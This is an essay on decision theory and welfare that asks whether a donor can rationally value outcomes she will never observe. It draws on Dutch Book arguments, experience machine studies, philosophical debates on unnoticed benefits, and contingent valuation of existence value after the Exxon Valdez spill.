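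Frank Ramsey, who put forward the Dutch Book argument in 1926, thought that the loss of money was a symptom of inconsistency. A person whose degrees of belief break the rules will value the same option differently when someone describes it differently. The donor values the two crates at 0.8 when she considers them separately, but she would value a single crate labelled "certain to do one unit of good" at 1. That inconsistency is in her own thinking, and no one has to verify anything to find it. Berkovitz may well be right that de Finetti did not mean this by coherence, but the donor can side with Ramsey.

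### Bets that pay only on discovery

Gilbert Harman noticed in 1983 that ordinary bets depend on what people find out. A bet on a horse, for example, pays when people find out that the horse has won. *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* (Weatherson 2001) illustrates this with the question of whether O. J. Simpson, whom a criminal jury acquitted, murdered his former wife. Suppose one bet pays if he did and another pays if he did not. The winner receives a dollar plus the interest it would have earned since the bet, to make up for any delay. It might still be sensible to offer less than 50 cents for each bet, because people may never find out for certain.

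It is easy to see why this is safe. Let A be any statement, and suppose that someone sells a bet on A for 50 cents and a bet on not-A for 30 cents. There are three ways things can go:

- People discover that A is true. She pays out a dollar and loses 20 cents.
- People discover that A is false. She again pays out a dollar and loses 20 cents.
- Nobody ever finds out. She pays nothing and keeps 80 cents.

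She may lose, but she isn't certain to, so prices that add up to less than a dollar no longer expose her to a Dutch Book. For a statement that nobody will ever settle, the sensible price of each bet is zero.

Weatherson builds a theory of probability on this. It has four rules:

1. A logical falsehood has probability 0.
2. A logical truth has probability 1.
3. If A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.
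4. P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

Ordinary probability obeys the same rules, but with a different set of logical truths. In classical logic, "A or not-A" is a logical truth, so rules 1, 2 and 4 make P(A) and P(not-A) add up to 1. *Intuitionistic logic* comes from mathematicians who would assert a statement only if they had a proof of it. They would not assert "A or not-A" until they could prove one or the other, so it isn't a logical truth in their logic. P(A) and P(not-A) can therefore add up to anything from 0 to 1.

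This appeals to people who think that someone with no evidence about A should have little or no confidence in either A or its denial. The statistician Glenn Shafer held that view, and he gave up the rule that the probabilities of incompatible statements add. Weatherson can keep that rule. If A and not-A both have probability 0, "A or not-A" also has probability 0, which is their sum.

Weatherson also has a Dutch Book argument for his rules. He calls a person incoherent if she puts a higher value on one list of bets than on another that is guaranteed to pay at least as much. Suppose one list has one-dollar bets on A and on B, and the other has one-dollar bets on "A or B" and on "A and B". In his theory, a bet on "A or B" wins only when people know A or know B. Both lists therefore pay nothing if people know neither, one dollar if they know just one, and two dollars if they know both. The lists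 must then have the same value, which is what rule 4 requires. Weatherson admits that the argument is "economically suspect", because it assumes that the value of a list of bets is the sum of their separate values. Two one-dollar prizes may be worth much more together than separately to someone who needs two dollars for a bus ticket.

Harman said it would beg the question to reply that the ordinary Dutch Book argument already shows that P(A) and P(not-A) must add up to 1, since this assumes that "A or not-A" is a logical truth. He was attacking attempts to explain logic in terms of probability, not recommending intuitionistic probability. He thought such attempts would lead people to intuitionistic logic, which he considered a mistake.

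### Measuring a belief and having one

Anyone who accepts classical logic can explain the low prices without changing the rules of probability. If a bet on A pays $1 only when somebody discovers that A is true, a fair price for it is the probability that A is true *and* somebody finds out. Suppose the probability of A is 0.7 and, whether A is true or false, there is a 0.8 chance that somebody will find out. The bet on A is then worth 56 cents and the bet on not-A is worth 24 cents. These prices add up to only 80 cents because there is a 0.2 chance that nobody ever finds out, but the probabilities of A and not-A still add up to 1.

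The same explanation applies to the colony. If no one can ever find out whether it flourishes, a bet that it does is worth nothing, however likely the donor thinks it is to flourish, so we can't infer the donor's beliefs from the bet's price.

De Finetti seems to have thought that bets measure a person's opinions. He spoke of using people's decisions to test opinions that we can't directly observe, and he worried that a bookmaker might tempt people to misstate them. Berkovitz points out that this worry would make no sense if the bet defined the opinion. On Berkovitz's reading, people can have degrees of expectation about unverifiable events, and de Finetti denied only that these count as probabilities. If so, the donor can stop calling her expectation of 0.7 a probability and still multiply it by 90.

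The settlers find out whether their colony flourishes, so there is a fact about it even by the standard of an intuitionist, who might say that there is no such fact until someone proves it. That view would also be odd here, because the settlers either have food or go without it, whether or not anyone has proved which.

Paying for the ship also differs from making a bet. As Weatherson says, a bettor generally cares whether people will discover that her statement is true, because that is when she gets paid. The launch benefits the settlers when their crops grow, and the donor doesn't have to collect anything. If she valued the launch like a bet that pays only on discovery, the 100 would not count and the launch would be worth −10. She would then make the same decision as her brother, but only because she had left the settlers out of the calculation.

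Intuitionistic probabilities are awkward for this kind of decision in any case, because the answer can depend on how she counts the bill, and it shouldn't. Suppose she gives success and failure a probability of 0 each. If she multiplies the net values by these probabilities, the launch is worth 0 × 90 + 0 × (−10) = 0, the same as staying home. If she counts the bill separately, because she is certain to pay it, the launch is worth −10. With ordinary probabilities, both methods give the same answer, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the whole bill is counted.

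### What her choices can't reveal

The donor's sister also wants to pay for the launch. She thinks success has a probability of only 0.35, but she gives it a net value of 180. She thinks failure has a probability of 0.65, and gives it a net value of about −4.6. Staying home is worth 0 to her too, so the launch is worth

0.35 × 180 + 0.65 × (−4.6) ≈ 63 − 3 = 60

The sisters make the same choice for different reasons. One is more hopeful, and the other cares more about success.

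The difficulty is general. Halving a state's probability and doubling the value of everything that might happen in it leaves the product of the two unchanged. If the other states' probabilities and values are also changed in offsetting ways, so that the probabilities still add up to 1, every act keeps its old expected utility. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, discusses this problem using prizes in different currencies.

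Tomorrow a dollar will be worth either 100 yen or 150 yen. A man is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the rate is 100 and receiving a dollar if it is 150. If a dollar is worth the same to him either way, he must think the two rates equally likely. But his choices also fit different probabilities. In yen, he is indifferent between receiving 100 at the first rate and 150 at the second, so if a *yen* is worth the same to him either way, he must think the first rate has a probability of 0.6 and the second a probability of 0.4.

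Savage got a single set of probabilities by assuming that a consequence is worth the same in every state. This often seems reasonable, but money may be worth less to a man in a state where he is too ill to spend it. The assumption would settle the matter for the sisters. The donor's sister can match her in every choice between acts of Savage's kind only by doubling all values in the state where a colony would flourish and cutting them to about 46 per cent in the state where it would fail. The bill of 10 then counts as 20 in one state and about 4.6 in the other. It would be strange to mind a bill more than four times as much because of something one will never learn. But an observer who rules this out is relying on a view about what people are like, because the sister's choices would be the same either way.

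Jeffrey's theory has a similar problem. Bolker showed that the same ranking of propositions usually fits more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities.

The sisters have the same preferences, but there still seems to be a real difference between them. If they talked about the launch, one would say that it will probably work, and the other that it probably won't but is worth trying. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that descriptions which lead to the same preferences are sometimes equivalent, but that some differ psychologically. This kind of difference also matters to anyone who wants to combine one person's knowledge with another's values, as when a doctor supplies the probabilities and a patient decides which outcomes she can accept.

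Choices can help when people are able to affect the outcome. Suppose a better engine would add 0.1 to the chance of success. The donor would pay up to 10 for it, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. If her sister pays *k* for it, the launch is worth

0.45 × (180 − 2*k*) + 0.55 × (−4.6 − 0.46*k*)

to her, which comes to about 60 when *k* is 16. She would therefore pay up to 16. An observer who watches them bid for the engine can tell them apart, provided that they agree about what it does. If the sister thought that it added only about 0.06, she would also stop at 10. Once the ship has left, there are no more engines to bid for. The observer has to ask the sisters what they believe and value, much as economists use surveys to value goods that leave no trace in people's behaviour.

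People who can't compare the colony with other goods are harder still to describe. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops completeness, along with the assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state. It represents a person's preferences by a set of probabilities, each paired with its own utilities. She prefers the launch if it has higher expected utility under every pair in the set. If it does under some pairs but not others, she has no settled preference. This may accurately describe many people who have never thought about settlers beyond the horizon.

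### Doing without a complete description of the world

In the numbers so far, "the colony flourishes" is a single outcome, but it could come true in countless ways. The settlers might live in domes or caves, and might or might not keep goats. If a utility function applies only to complete worlds, the donor seems to need a value for every arrangement of every particle before she can say what a flourishing colony is worth.

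*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (Demski, 2020) argues against a view it calls *reductive utility*. In this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a utility function assigns each world a number, and a computer could calculate that number to any desired precision. Reductive utility already allows preferences about things that nobody observes, but Demski objects that it requires too much. If the universe consists of quarks and someone cares about beauty, her utility function has to include a way of detecting beauty in a list of quarks.

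Demski prefers the Jeffrey-Bolker theory because it doesn't need complete worlds. A person gives values to events she can think about, and the values must be consistent when she splits an event into parts. Suppose the donor gives a flourishing colony with music a value of 105 and one without music a value of 85, and thinks that a flourishing colony has a 0.75 chance of having music. Then a flourishing colony must be worth 0.75 × 105 + 0.25 × 85 = 100 to her. She can also consider goats, but she never has to describe a world completely. The theory treats tables and chairs the same way as quarks, since she infers all of them from experience.

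In his main example, you get 10 units of utility if you ever push a button and −10 if you never do. A computer that reads through a complete history of the world can print "10" and stop when it reaches a push. If there is no push, it will read forever without being able to print "−10", because the push might always come the next day. So the utility function isn't computable, and reductive utility excludes it. Observation can also settle the matter in only one direction, because you can see that someone has pushed the button but can't see on any day that nobody ever will.

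An agent in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory needs only a probability that the button will ever be pushed. Suppose it starts with 1/2 for "never", 1/4 for the first day, 1/8 for the second, and so on. After one day without a push, the probability that the button will ever be pushed falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two days it falls to 1/5. The expected utility falls from 0 to about −3.3 and then to −6. Each step is simple arithmetic, although no computer could calculate the utility of the whole history.

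A reviewer commenting below the post agrees that it is hard to say what a preference is about when our picture of physics may change, but thinks the Jeffrey-Bolker theory offers only a hint of a solution, because it doesn't specify the language of the agent's propositions or how the agent should revise its values after an observation. The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate, and points to another theory that deals with changes in physics and keeps the utility function. These are fair criticisms of a general theory of agents, but they matter less to the donor, who already has a language for describing the colony and won't receive any observations from it.

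Demski leans towards *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to unsettled statements, including mathematical ones. An agent is coherent by this standard if no bettor who can work out his bets in a reasonable time can exploit the agent without limit. Demski admits that such an agent might put off a task for ever if delay had some benefit, believing every day that it would get round to it eventually. The belief would be false but still "perfectly coherent", since it would never be refuted. The donor could likewise spend the rest of her life giving the colony a 0.7 chance of flourishing, when it had died out in its second year.

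## Whether people care about differences they will never notice

The axioms of decision theory allow for both the donor and her brother, who ranks only his own experiences, but they don't show which of the two most people resemble. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to find out by asking people to choose between lives, or between objects, that seem the same but aren't. Philosophers also disagree about whether the donor benefits if a colony she never hears from does well. People can want something without thinking it will benefit them, and the experiments don't always distinguish what people want from what they think is good for them.

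### Nozick's machine

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines that neuropsychologists can give you any experience you want. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and it would seem to you that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. He asks whether you should plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, and thought their refusal showed that they care about more than how their lives feel "from the inside".

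In 1989 Nozick changed his experience machine story to remove some excuses for refusing to plug in. In the new version, friendly beings from another galaxy supply the machines, other people can use them too, and you forget that you ever plugged in. If you care only about your experiences, you should then accept, because the machine offers better ones and you will never notice that they are false.

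In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave the 1974 story to 79 first-year marketing and philosophy students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. Their reasons make this result less impressive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused had ignored part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people. In the 1974 story users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, and 9 per cent of those who refused said something like "getting out every two years would be depressing", which someone who cared only about experience could also say.

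The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even a sincere preference for reality comes from a desire for pleasure, which he thought shapes all our other desires. Perhaps people refuse the machine because the thought of living in a tank upsets them. But what causes a desire may differ from what the desire is for. A man may love the sea because he had happy holidays there as a child, and still want the sea itself. We could also imagine offering people a pill that instantly removes any distress about choosing the machine. Anyone who turned down both would have some reason other than sparing her own feelings.

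### Leaving a machine you are already in

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine an official telling them that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine by mistake, because someone else was supposed to be connected. They could return to their real lives, or stay and forget the conversation. The McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes a passage in which the official explains that any unpleasantness so far was only there to lead to greater pleasure.

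De Brigard gave different students different descriptions of their real lives. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, reports that 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine when they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when they were really millionaires in Monaco. When De Brigard said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent stayed. He attributed the reluctance to leave to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. If students had refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, they should have wanted to leave De Brigard's.

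The prison result is weak evidence, because a person can value reality highly and still not want to go to prison for it. Yet when the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes how far opinion moved, it gives only the figure from the prison version, in which 13 per cent chose reality. The Monaco version is harder to interpret. Half the students gave up the only life they had known, which status quo bias would have discouraged, but some may have liked the idea of being rich.

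Leaving would also mean losing everyone they seemed to know. According to Weijers, a critic named Smith found that this loss may make the bias look considerably larger than it is. Smith ran a similar test on a more varied group of people in two countries, placing more emphasis on having to start life again, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, suggests that people's dislike of risk may also affect their answers. He points out that users of virtual environments such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there. But those users know the environment is virtual, and real people control many of the characters they meet, so we can't infer from their contentment whether they would settle for a world with nobody else in it.

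### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to write a story in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose between them for good, and he will forget having chosen. Weijers asked about eighty students what was best for Boris, leaving aside his family and everyone else, and about 55 per cent chose the machine.

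Only 16 per cent had been willing to enter Nozick's machine, but the two stories differ in more than the status quo. The second is about someone else and describes how enjoyable the machine is. Two versions that Weijers had tested the year before give a better idea of how much the status quo matters. Both were about a stranger, but in one he had already spent half his life in a machine. In that version 75 of 124 students (60 per cent) chose the machine for him, compared with 45 of 93 (48 per cent) in the other. If the change made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about one time in twenty. Weijers concluded only that his new story did not provide strong evidence for or against the view that only mental states affect how well off someone is.

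Rowland objected that Boris would have much more fun in the machine, so someone could choose it for him while thinking that reality is also good for him, just not good enough to make up for the lost pleasure. *Experience machines, conflicting intuitions and the bipartite characterization of well-being* (2018) likewise argues that people's answers are calculations about trade-offs and do not reveal what they think is valuable.

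Rowland therefore made the two lives equally long and equally happy, and recruited 81 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Seventy-three of them chose the real life for Boris. Seven of the other eight had either ticked the wrong box or thought that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

According to the *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Rowland made a serious mistake by not letting people answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies in a footnote that everyone had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. He adds that indifferent people should have split about evenly between the boxes. This last point is doubtful because Boris loses nothing by living in reality. Someone who is 98 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality for him, in case she is wrong.

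Rowland's result therefore shows only that most people give some weight to reality, not how much. Even a little is more than the donor's brother gives it. A better objection is that Rowland asked what was good for Boris, not what people wanted for themselves. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also suspect that moral opinions affect such comparisons, since a person can do some good in the real world. Rowland told people to ignore effects on others, but they may not have done so.

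Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 per cent of people would enter the machine, while 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Unlike the machine, the pill changes how people feel without changing what they perceive, so someone who takes it might feel cheerful at a funeral but would still know where they were. People may accept artificial pleasure more readily when it leaves them in touch with the world, or they may simply be more used to pills.

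Philosophers seem little better than anyone else at following these stories. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr found evidence against the idea that philosophical training protects people from bias. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had ignored part of the story or added something to it.

*What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, a paper by Arrieta Zefferino and the economist Lukas Bolte, describes an experiment closer to the donor's situation. Participants made choices for other people who believed something false. Of the participants, 42 per cent thought the other person's welfare depended only on reality, 29 per cent thought it depended on both reality and his beliefs, and 22 per cent agreed with the donor's brother that it depended only on his beliefs. So roughly seven in ten gave some weight to facts the person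 would never learn. However, the participants knew the truth when they chose, so they may have followed their own view of what is good for people rather than what the other person would have wanted.

### Copies and originals

Many people care about differences that they can't perceive, even outside thought experiments like the experience machine. A widow would probably not exchange her wedding ring for an identical one.

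Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom (2008) tested whether young children feel this way, using a conjuring trick that made a machine appear to copy objects. Some children brought a toy or blanket they regularly slept with, and others brought a toy they merely liked. When the experimenters offered them a choice between the original and the "copy", the children with a cherished object were less willing to accept the copy. A few wouldn't even let the experimenters put it in the machine. In a second study, children often valued an object more than its copy if they had heard that it once belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. They showed no such preference when the object was special because it was made of silver.

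George Newman and Bloom (2012) asked adults about imaginary cases in which someone duplicates a painting or another object. They concluded that people value an original painting more than a perfect copy mainly because the original is the result of a unique creative act and because the artist physically touched it.

These preferences are about an object's history, which nobody can see by looking at it. But the people in both studies knew which object was which. A child may sleep better with her old blanket because she believes it's the same one, and someone who cares only about experiences could want that too. To find out whether she cares about more than the belief, we would have to ask whether she would mind her parents replacing the blanket if she would never suspect it. A small child may not be able to answer that question, and although an adult could, the experiments on originals and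 copies didn't include it.

### Whether an unnoticed success benefits anyone

Suppose a thief replaces a collector's painting with a copy so good that nobody ever finds out. The collector no longer has the original he wanted, but it isn't obvious that he is worse off.

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble defends the *experience requirement*, according to which something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects how that being's experiences feel. The requirement restricts what can benefit or harm people but lets them prefer anything, so it is not a form of verificationism.

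In *The Experience Requirement on Well-Being*, Eden Lin (2021) states the experience requirement as the claim that one person can be better off than another only if their experiences feel different in some way. This doesn't imply that pleasure is the only good, since someone could accept the requirement and also think that an exciting or varied life is better than a merely pleasant one.

Lin thinks the most promising argument for the requirement starts from the fact that things can go well or badly only for beings that can feel. Nothing is good or bad for a stone. If events that nobody feels could benefit a person, it seems that they could benefit a stone too. Lin replies that perhaps a being must be able to feel to have a welfare at all, but need not feel every benefit. Similarly, a club may give its prize only to members even though winning it doesn't affect their membership. Lin tentatively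 concludes that there is no compelling case for the requirement, which is weaker than saying that it is false.

Thomas Nagel gave the best-known reason to reject the requirement in his essay *Death* (1970). Suppose a man's friends betray him and despise him behind his back but are always polite to his face. If the requirement is true, this is no misfortune for him as long as he never suffers from it. Nagel thinks that finding out about a betrayal makes us unhappy because being betrayed is already bad. A defender can reply that we dislike betrayal because it usually leads to suffering, and that we keep disliking it when we imagine a case where it doesn't.

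Ordinary opinion doesn't clearly favour either side. Weijers says that people without philosophical training often answer confidently when asked whether events they never experience can make their lives worse, then contradict themselves when he asks about an insult behind their backs. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues describe experiments by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron about a cheerful man who doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated the man's life before and after they learned of the deception. Their ratings depended mostly on how he felt, but the deception mattered more when they were asked whether he had a "good life" than whether he was "happy".

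This partly fits a distinction in Shelly Kagan's *Me and My Life* (1994). Kagan imagines a businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. Kagan suggests that the deception may make the businessman's *life* go worse without making *him* worse off, since his mind and body are no different. But the participants also gave more weight to the deception when they judged whether the man was "doing well", which sounds more like a question about him than about his life.

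Bronsteen and colleagues ran experiments about a painter called Richard, varying how happy he was, whether he had ever wanted to paint, and how much recognition he got. All three affected how well people thought his life had gone, and happiness had an especially strong effect. But Richard would have known about all three, so the experiments don't show whether people care about benefits that nobody notices.

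### The stranger on the train

Many philosophers think that people are better off when they get what they want, whether or not they know it. Derek Parfit raised a difficulty for the simplest version of this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose you meet a stranger on a train with a seemingly fatal disease, and you strongly want her to recover. You never see her again and forget about her, and much later she is cured. It is hard to believe that her cure makes *your* life go better.

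Parfit considers limiting the view to desires about one's own life. He imagines an exile who wanted to be a good parent and cannot hear from his children. Their lives go badly, partly because of mistakes he made in raising them. On the limited view this is bad for him even though he never learns of it, because he wanted to succeed as a parent and has failed.

The donor could want the settlers to flourish, which is a desire about them, or she could want to have helped found a place where people flourish, which is also about her. If the settlers do well, the limited view implies that she is better off only if she has the second desire, so whether she benefits depends on a rather fine point about how she thinks of her gift. A desire to have helped the stranger on the train would count in the same way.

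The philosopher Mark Overvold pointed out another problem, about sacrifice, in 1980. The donor has given up her savings for people she will never meet, which we would call a sacrifice. If the launch's value of 60 to her measured her welfare, paying would make her 60 better off and would not be a sacrifice. The 60 is therefore better read as a measure of her preference than of her welfare.

People who prefer the experience machine raise a different problem for the view that what is good for people is getting what they want. The view implies that they would be better off inside, yet most people think that life in the machine is not a good one. In *The Experience Machine*, Bramble (2016) therefore doubts that the story refutes only the view that nothing but pleasure is good for us.

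### Promises to the dead

A dying man asks a friend to publish his poems, and after the funeral the friend burns them. If this harms anyone, we have to say who and when, because the man no longer exists when the poems are burned. Epicurus, who thought that everything good or bad consists in sensation, concluded that nothing is bad for the dead.

George Pitcher proposed in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) that the victim was the man as he was when alive. He denied that this requires the fire to affect the past. In his example, if the world were to blow up during the presidency after Ronald Reagan's, it would be true during Reagan's term that he was the second-to-last president, but the explosion wouldn't have changed anything about him at the time. Similarly, the fire makes it true that the man was relying on a friend who would let him down.

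Joel Feinberg accepted this in *Harm to Others* (1984), where he treats harm as a setback to a person's interests. He held that the man was in a harmed condition from the time he first had so much at stake in the fate of his poems, which may have been years before the fire, while he was writing happily. Some readers will find this harder to believe than the claim that the fire did him no harm.

If Pitcher is right, the donor's death makes little difference. Suppose the colony fails in its second year. Then it was already true on the day of the launch that her hopes would not be fulfilled, whether she dies the next day or lives another fifty years. Someone who accepts the experience requirement will say she is not harmed in either case.

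### Reasons that don't depend on benefit

The donor doesn't need to win this argument to have a reason to pay. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen distinguished two ways of caring about other people. If you feel sick when you hear that someone is being tortured, your concern is *sympathy*, and you benefit when the torture stops. If you don't feel any worse but think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, your concern is *commitment*. Once the settlers are out of reach, their fortunes will no longer affect how the donor feels, so her concern for them can only be commitment.

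Even Bramble could agree that the launch does some good, because the settlers will feel its benefits. The experience requirement implies that the donor cannot benefit from it, but she was not paying for her own benefit.

Keeping the promise about the poems is harder to justify. If nobody ever reads them, and the experience requirement is true, then publishing them benefits no one. The friend could still think that he ought to publish them because he gave his word. The collector can coherently rank the original painting above the copy, but nobody will feel the difference and no one has promised him anything, so his only reason to insist on the original is that he wants it.

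### What would settle the matter

A better experiment could show how many people resemble the donor. It would use real money and leave participants with the same beliefs whatever they chose. For example, each participant could make forty choices between keeping a sum and raising the chance that a stranger receives medical treatment. A computer would pick one choice at random and carry it out. Everyone would get the same payment, and any money they had given up would be deducted from a later bill that combines it with other charges. The experimenters would never tell anyone whether the stranger was treated. The amount people gave up would show how much they would pay for a result they would never hear about.

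They might still be paying for the pleasure of having chosen kindly. To test this, the experimenters could offer, before people give, to reveal for a small fee which of two clinics actually treats its patients. Anyone who wanted the stranger to recover would want to know which clinic to choose, but there would be little reason to pay just to feel generous, since giving to either clinic would allow that.

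No experiment of this kind can show whether the stranger's recovery is good for the person who paid for it, because both sides can agree about everything that happens and everything that anyone feels. Those who accept the experience requirement would have a stronger case if they could explain why a being must feel each benefit, rather than just be capable of feeling. Their opponents still need to explain why a secret betrayal harms a man when the recovery of a stranger he has forgotten does nothing for him.

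## Whether a stated preference can be trusted when no behaviour reveals it

For decades economists have asked people what they would pay for things they will never use or see, usually because a court or a government needed a figure. Respondents don't have to pay anything, and many economists doubt that their answers mean much.

### A wilderness one will never visit

Early in the twentieth century, American songbirds seemed to be disappearing. Ornithologists warned, on shaky evidence, that insects would eat everyone up without birds to control them. The conservationist Aldo Leopold, whom Banzhaf (2017) quotes, remarked that the evidence "had to be economic in order to be valid". People wanted the birds to survive but felt they needed an economic justification for saving them.

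In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), John Krutilla, an economist at Resources for the Future, counted the survival of a unique landscape as part of the real income of those who care about it. He noticed that some people are glad there is still wilderness in North America but would be appalled to find themselves in it. Economists now remember the paper mainly for its list of reasons for valuing nature, according to Resources for the Future's *Conservation Reconsidered Turns 50* (2017).

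*Existence value* is what a person would pay for a wilderness or a species to survive, apart from any use she will make of it. Economists also call it non-use or passive use value. In an introduction to an article by Krutilla (1967), Ann Bartuska contrasts a local user of public land with someone 2,000 miles away who values just knowing that it remains in its natural state.

Economists generally prefer to infer values from choices, because people can state a value without having to act on it. They can estimate what a lake is worth to anglers from how far they drive to reach it. The person 2,000 miles away makes no such trip. She may give to a conservation charity, but the gift is a poor measure of what the land is worth to her. She may give less than that because she expects other people's gifts to be enough, or more because she likes the people who run the charity.

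When no behaviour reveals a preference, economists ask people about it. In *contingent valuation*, an interviewer describes a plan to protect something and asks what the respondent would pay for it, or whether she would pay a certain sum. The method is called contingent because her answer depends on the plan described.

### Ohio v. Department of the Interior

American law makes polluters pay for damage to natural resources that the public owns or manages. In 1986 the Department of the Interior issued rules for calculating what they owe. Officials had to use market prices where possible, and could count existence value only if they found no value in use. Under these rules, a dead fur seal was worth $15, the price of its pelt.

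Several states and environmental groups challenged the rules. In *Ohio v. Department of the Interior* (1989), a federal appeals court held that the department had misread the law. Existence values, the judges wrote, "reflect utility derived by humans from a resource", so they belong in an assessment of damage. Companies also challenged the rules, arguing that contingent valuation was speculative and likely to exaggerate, but the judges rejected this argument and let the department keep the method.

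They issued the decision in July, four months after the worst tanker spill in American waters until then. The method was still young. *Measuring nonuse damages using contingent valuation* (Desvousges, 2010) mentions only two nationally prominent studies from before the spill. Both were about water quality, and neither dealt with a major oil spill at sea.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska. The state expected to sue for lost existence value, so it paid for a survey. Carson, Mitchell and colleagues spent eighteen months on the questionnaire, with six focus groups and four pilot surveys (*Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, 2003).

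Interviewers then went to a random sample of about 1,600 homes across the United States, and 1,043 people took part. The response rate was 75 per cent, excluding empty homes and households that didn't speak English. Each interview lasted about 40 minutes. For almost half of it, the interviewer used maps and photographs to explain the spill and a plan to prevent another. Respondents learned that people had found 22,600 dead birds and that the oil had probably killed between 75,000 and 150,000. They also learned that no species was in danger of extinction and that the bird populations should recover within three to five years. The researchers left out photographs of oiled birds so that any bias would be towards low figures.

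Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years, by which time all tankers would need double hulls. The escorts would help to prevent accidents and keep any spilled oil from spreading. The oil companies would pay part of the cost through a special tax, and each household would pay a tax once. The interviewer mentioned some reasons for voting against the plan, for example that a household might have better uses for the money. He then named a sum and asked the respondent how she would vote if the plan cost her household that much. The researchers had divided the homes at random among four sums:

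| Tax per household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

The interviewer then asked those who had voted for the plan about a higher sum and the rest about a lower one. Someone who accepted $30 and refused $60 would presumably pay something in between. Carson and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal and fitted a curve to these ranges, which gave a median of about $30. There were about 90.8 million English-speaking households in the country, so they put the national total at $2.8 billion.

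The mean was higher than the median because some households would pay far more than $30. Carson and colleagues also worked out the lowest mean that the answers allow, by supposing that every household would pay only the bottom of its range. About 29 per cent of households would then pay nothing, 2.9 per cent would pay $5, and so on up to the 8.8 per cent who would pay $250:

0.029 × 5 + 0.150 × 10 + 0.157 × 30 + 0.157 × 60 + 0.132 × 120 + 0.088 × 250 ≈ $53.60

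That would have made the total almost $4.9 billion, but in their original report they used the median.

Jerry Hausman, an economist and a leading critic of contingent valuation (not the Hausman who wrote about what people mean by "prefer"), later estimated with two colleagues that the recreation lost in the Sound was worth about $4 million. If both figures are right, people who might have gone boating or fishing there lost about one seven-hundredth as much as the country as a whole. Exxon settled with Alaska and the federal government for $1 billion in damages, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on responding to the spill and on restoration.

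The answers were fairly orderly. Richer people would pay more than poorer people, and only three respondents voted to pay more than 2 per cent of their income. Some respondents didn't believe what the interviewers said, which provided a useful check. People who expected a second spill to do much more damage than the first would pay well above the average, while those who expected no damage, or thought the escort ships wouldn't work, would pay much less. Two years later, other interviewers asked a new national sample the same questions and got almost identical results.

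### The panel's conditions

After the spill, Congress passed a law requiring new rules for assessing the damage from oil. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write them, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether contingent valuation was reliable enough to use.

*Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (Arrow, Solow and colleagues, 1993) starts from the problem that there is no market against which to check what people say they would pay. Some researchers had tried to create one. Researchers in Norway asked people whether they would pay to join an environmental organisation, and later gave many of them the chance to join. They were much less willing to pay than they had said. Others in Montana asked one group whether it would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another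 group to give it. Fewer people gave than said they would, but those who did gave about as much as the first group had promised.

The panel concluded that surveys tend to exaggerate what people would pay. To offset this, it recommended that researchers interview people in person, remind them of similar undamaged places and of other things they could buy, ask them to explain their answers, and choose the more cautious design when in doubt. It also recommended asking people to vote on a fixed sum rather than name their own. Someone who names her own figure can exaggerate it to make a point without having to pay it, but a person who wouldn't pay $30 has no such reason to vote for a $30 tax.

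The panel would consider a survey unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents didn't understand the task, or if their answers did not vary enough with the scale of the damage. A survey that met the panel's standards could be "the starting point of a judicial process" in which the two sides could argue about whether the figure was too high.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

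The panel's condition about scale came from embarrassing results. The best-known is in the monograph by Desvousges and his colleagues, who told people about migratory birds that die when they land on ponds containing oil, and asked what they would pay for measures to prevent it. One group heard that the measures would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88.

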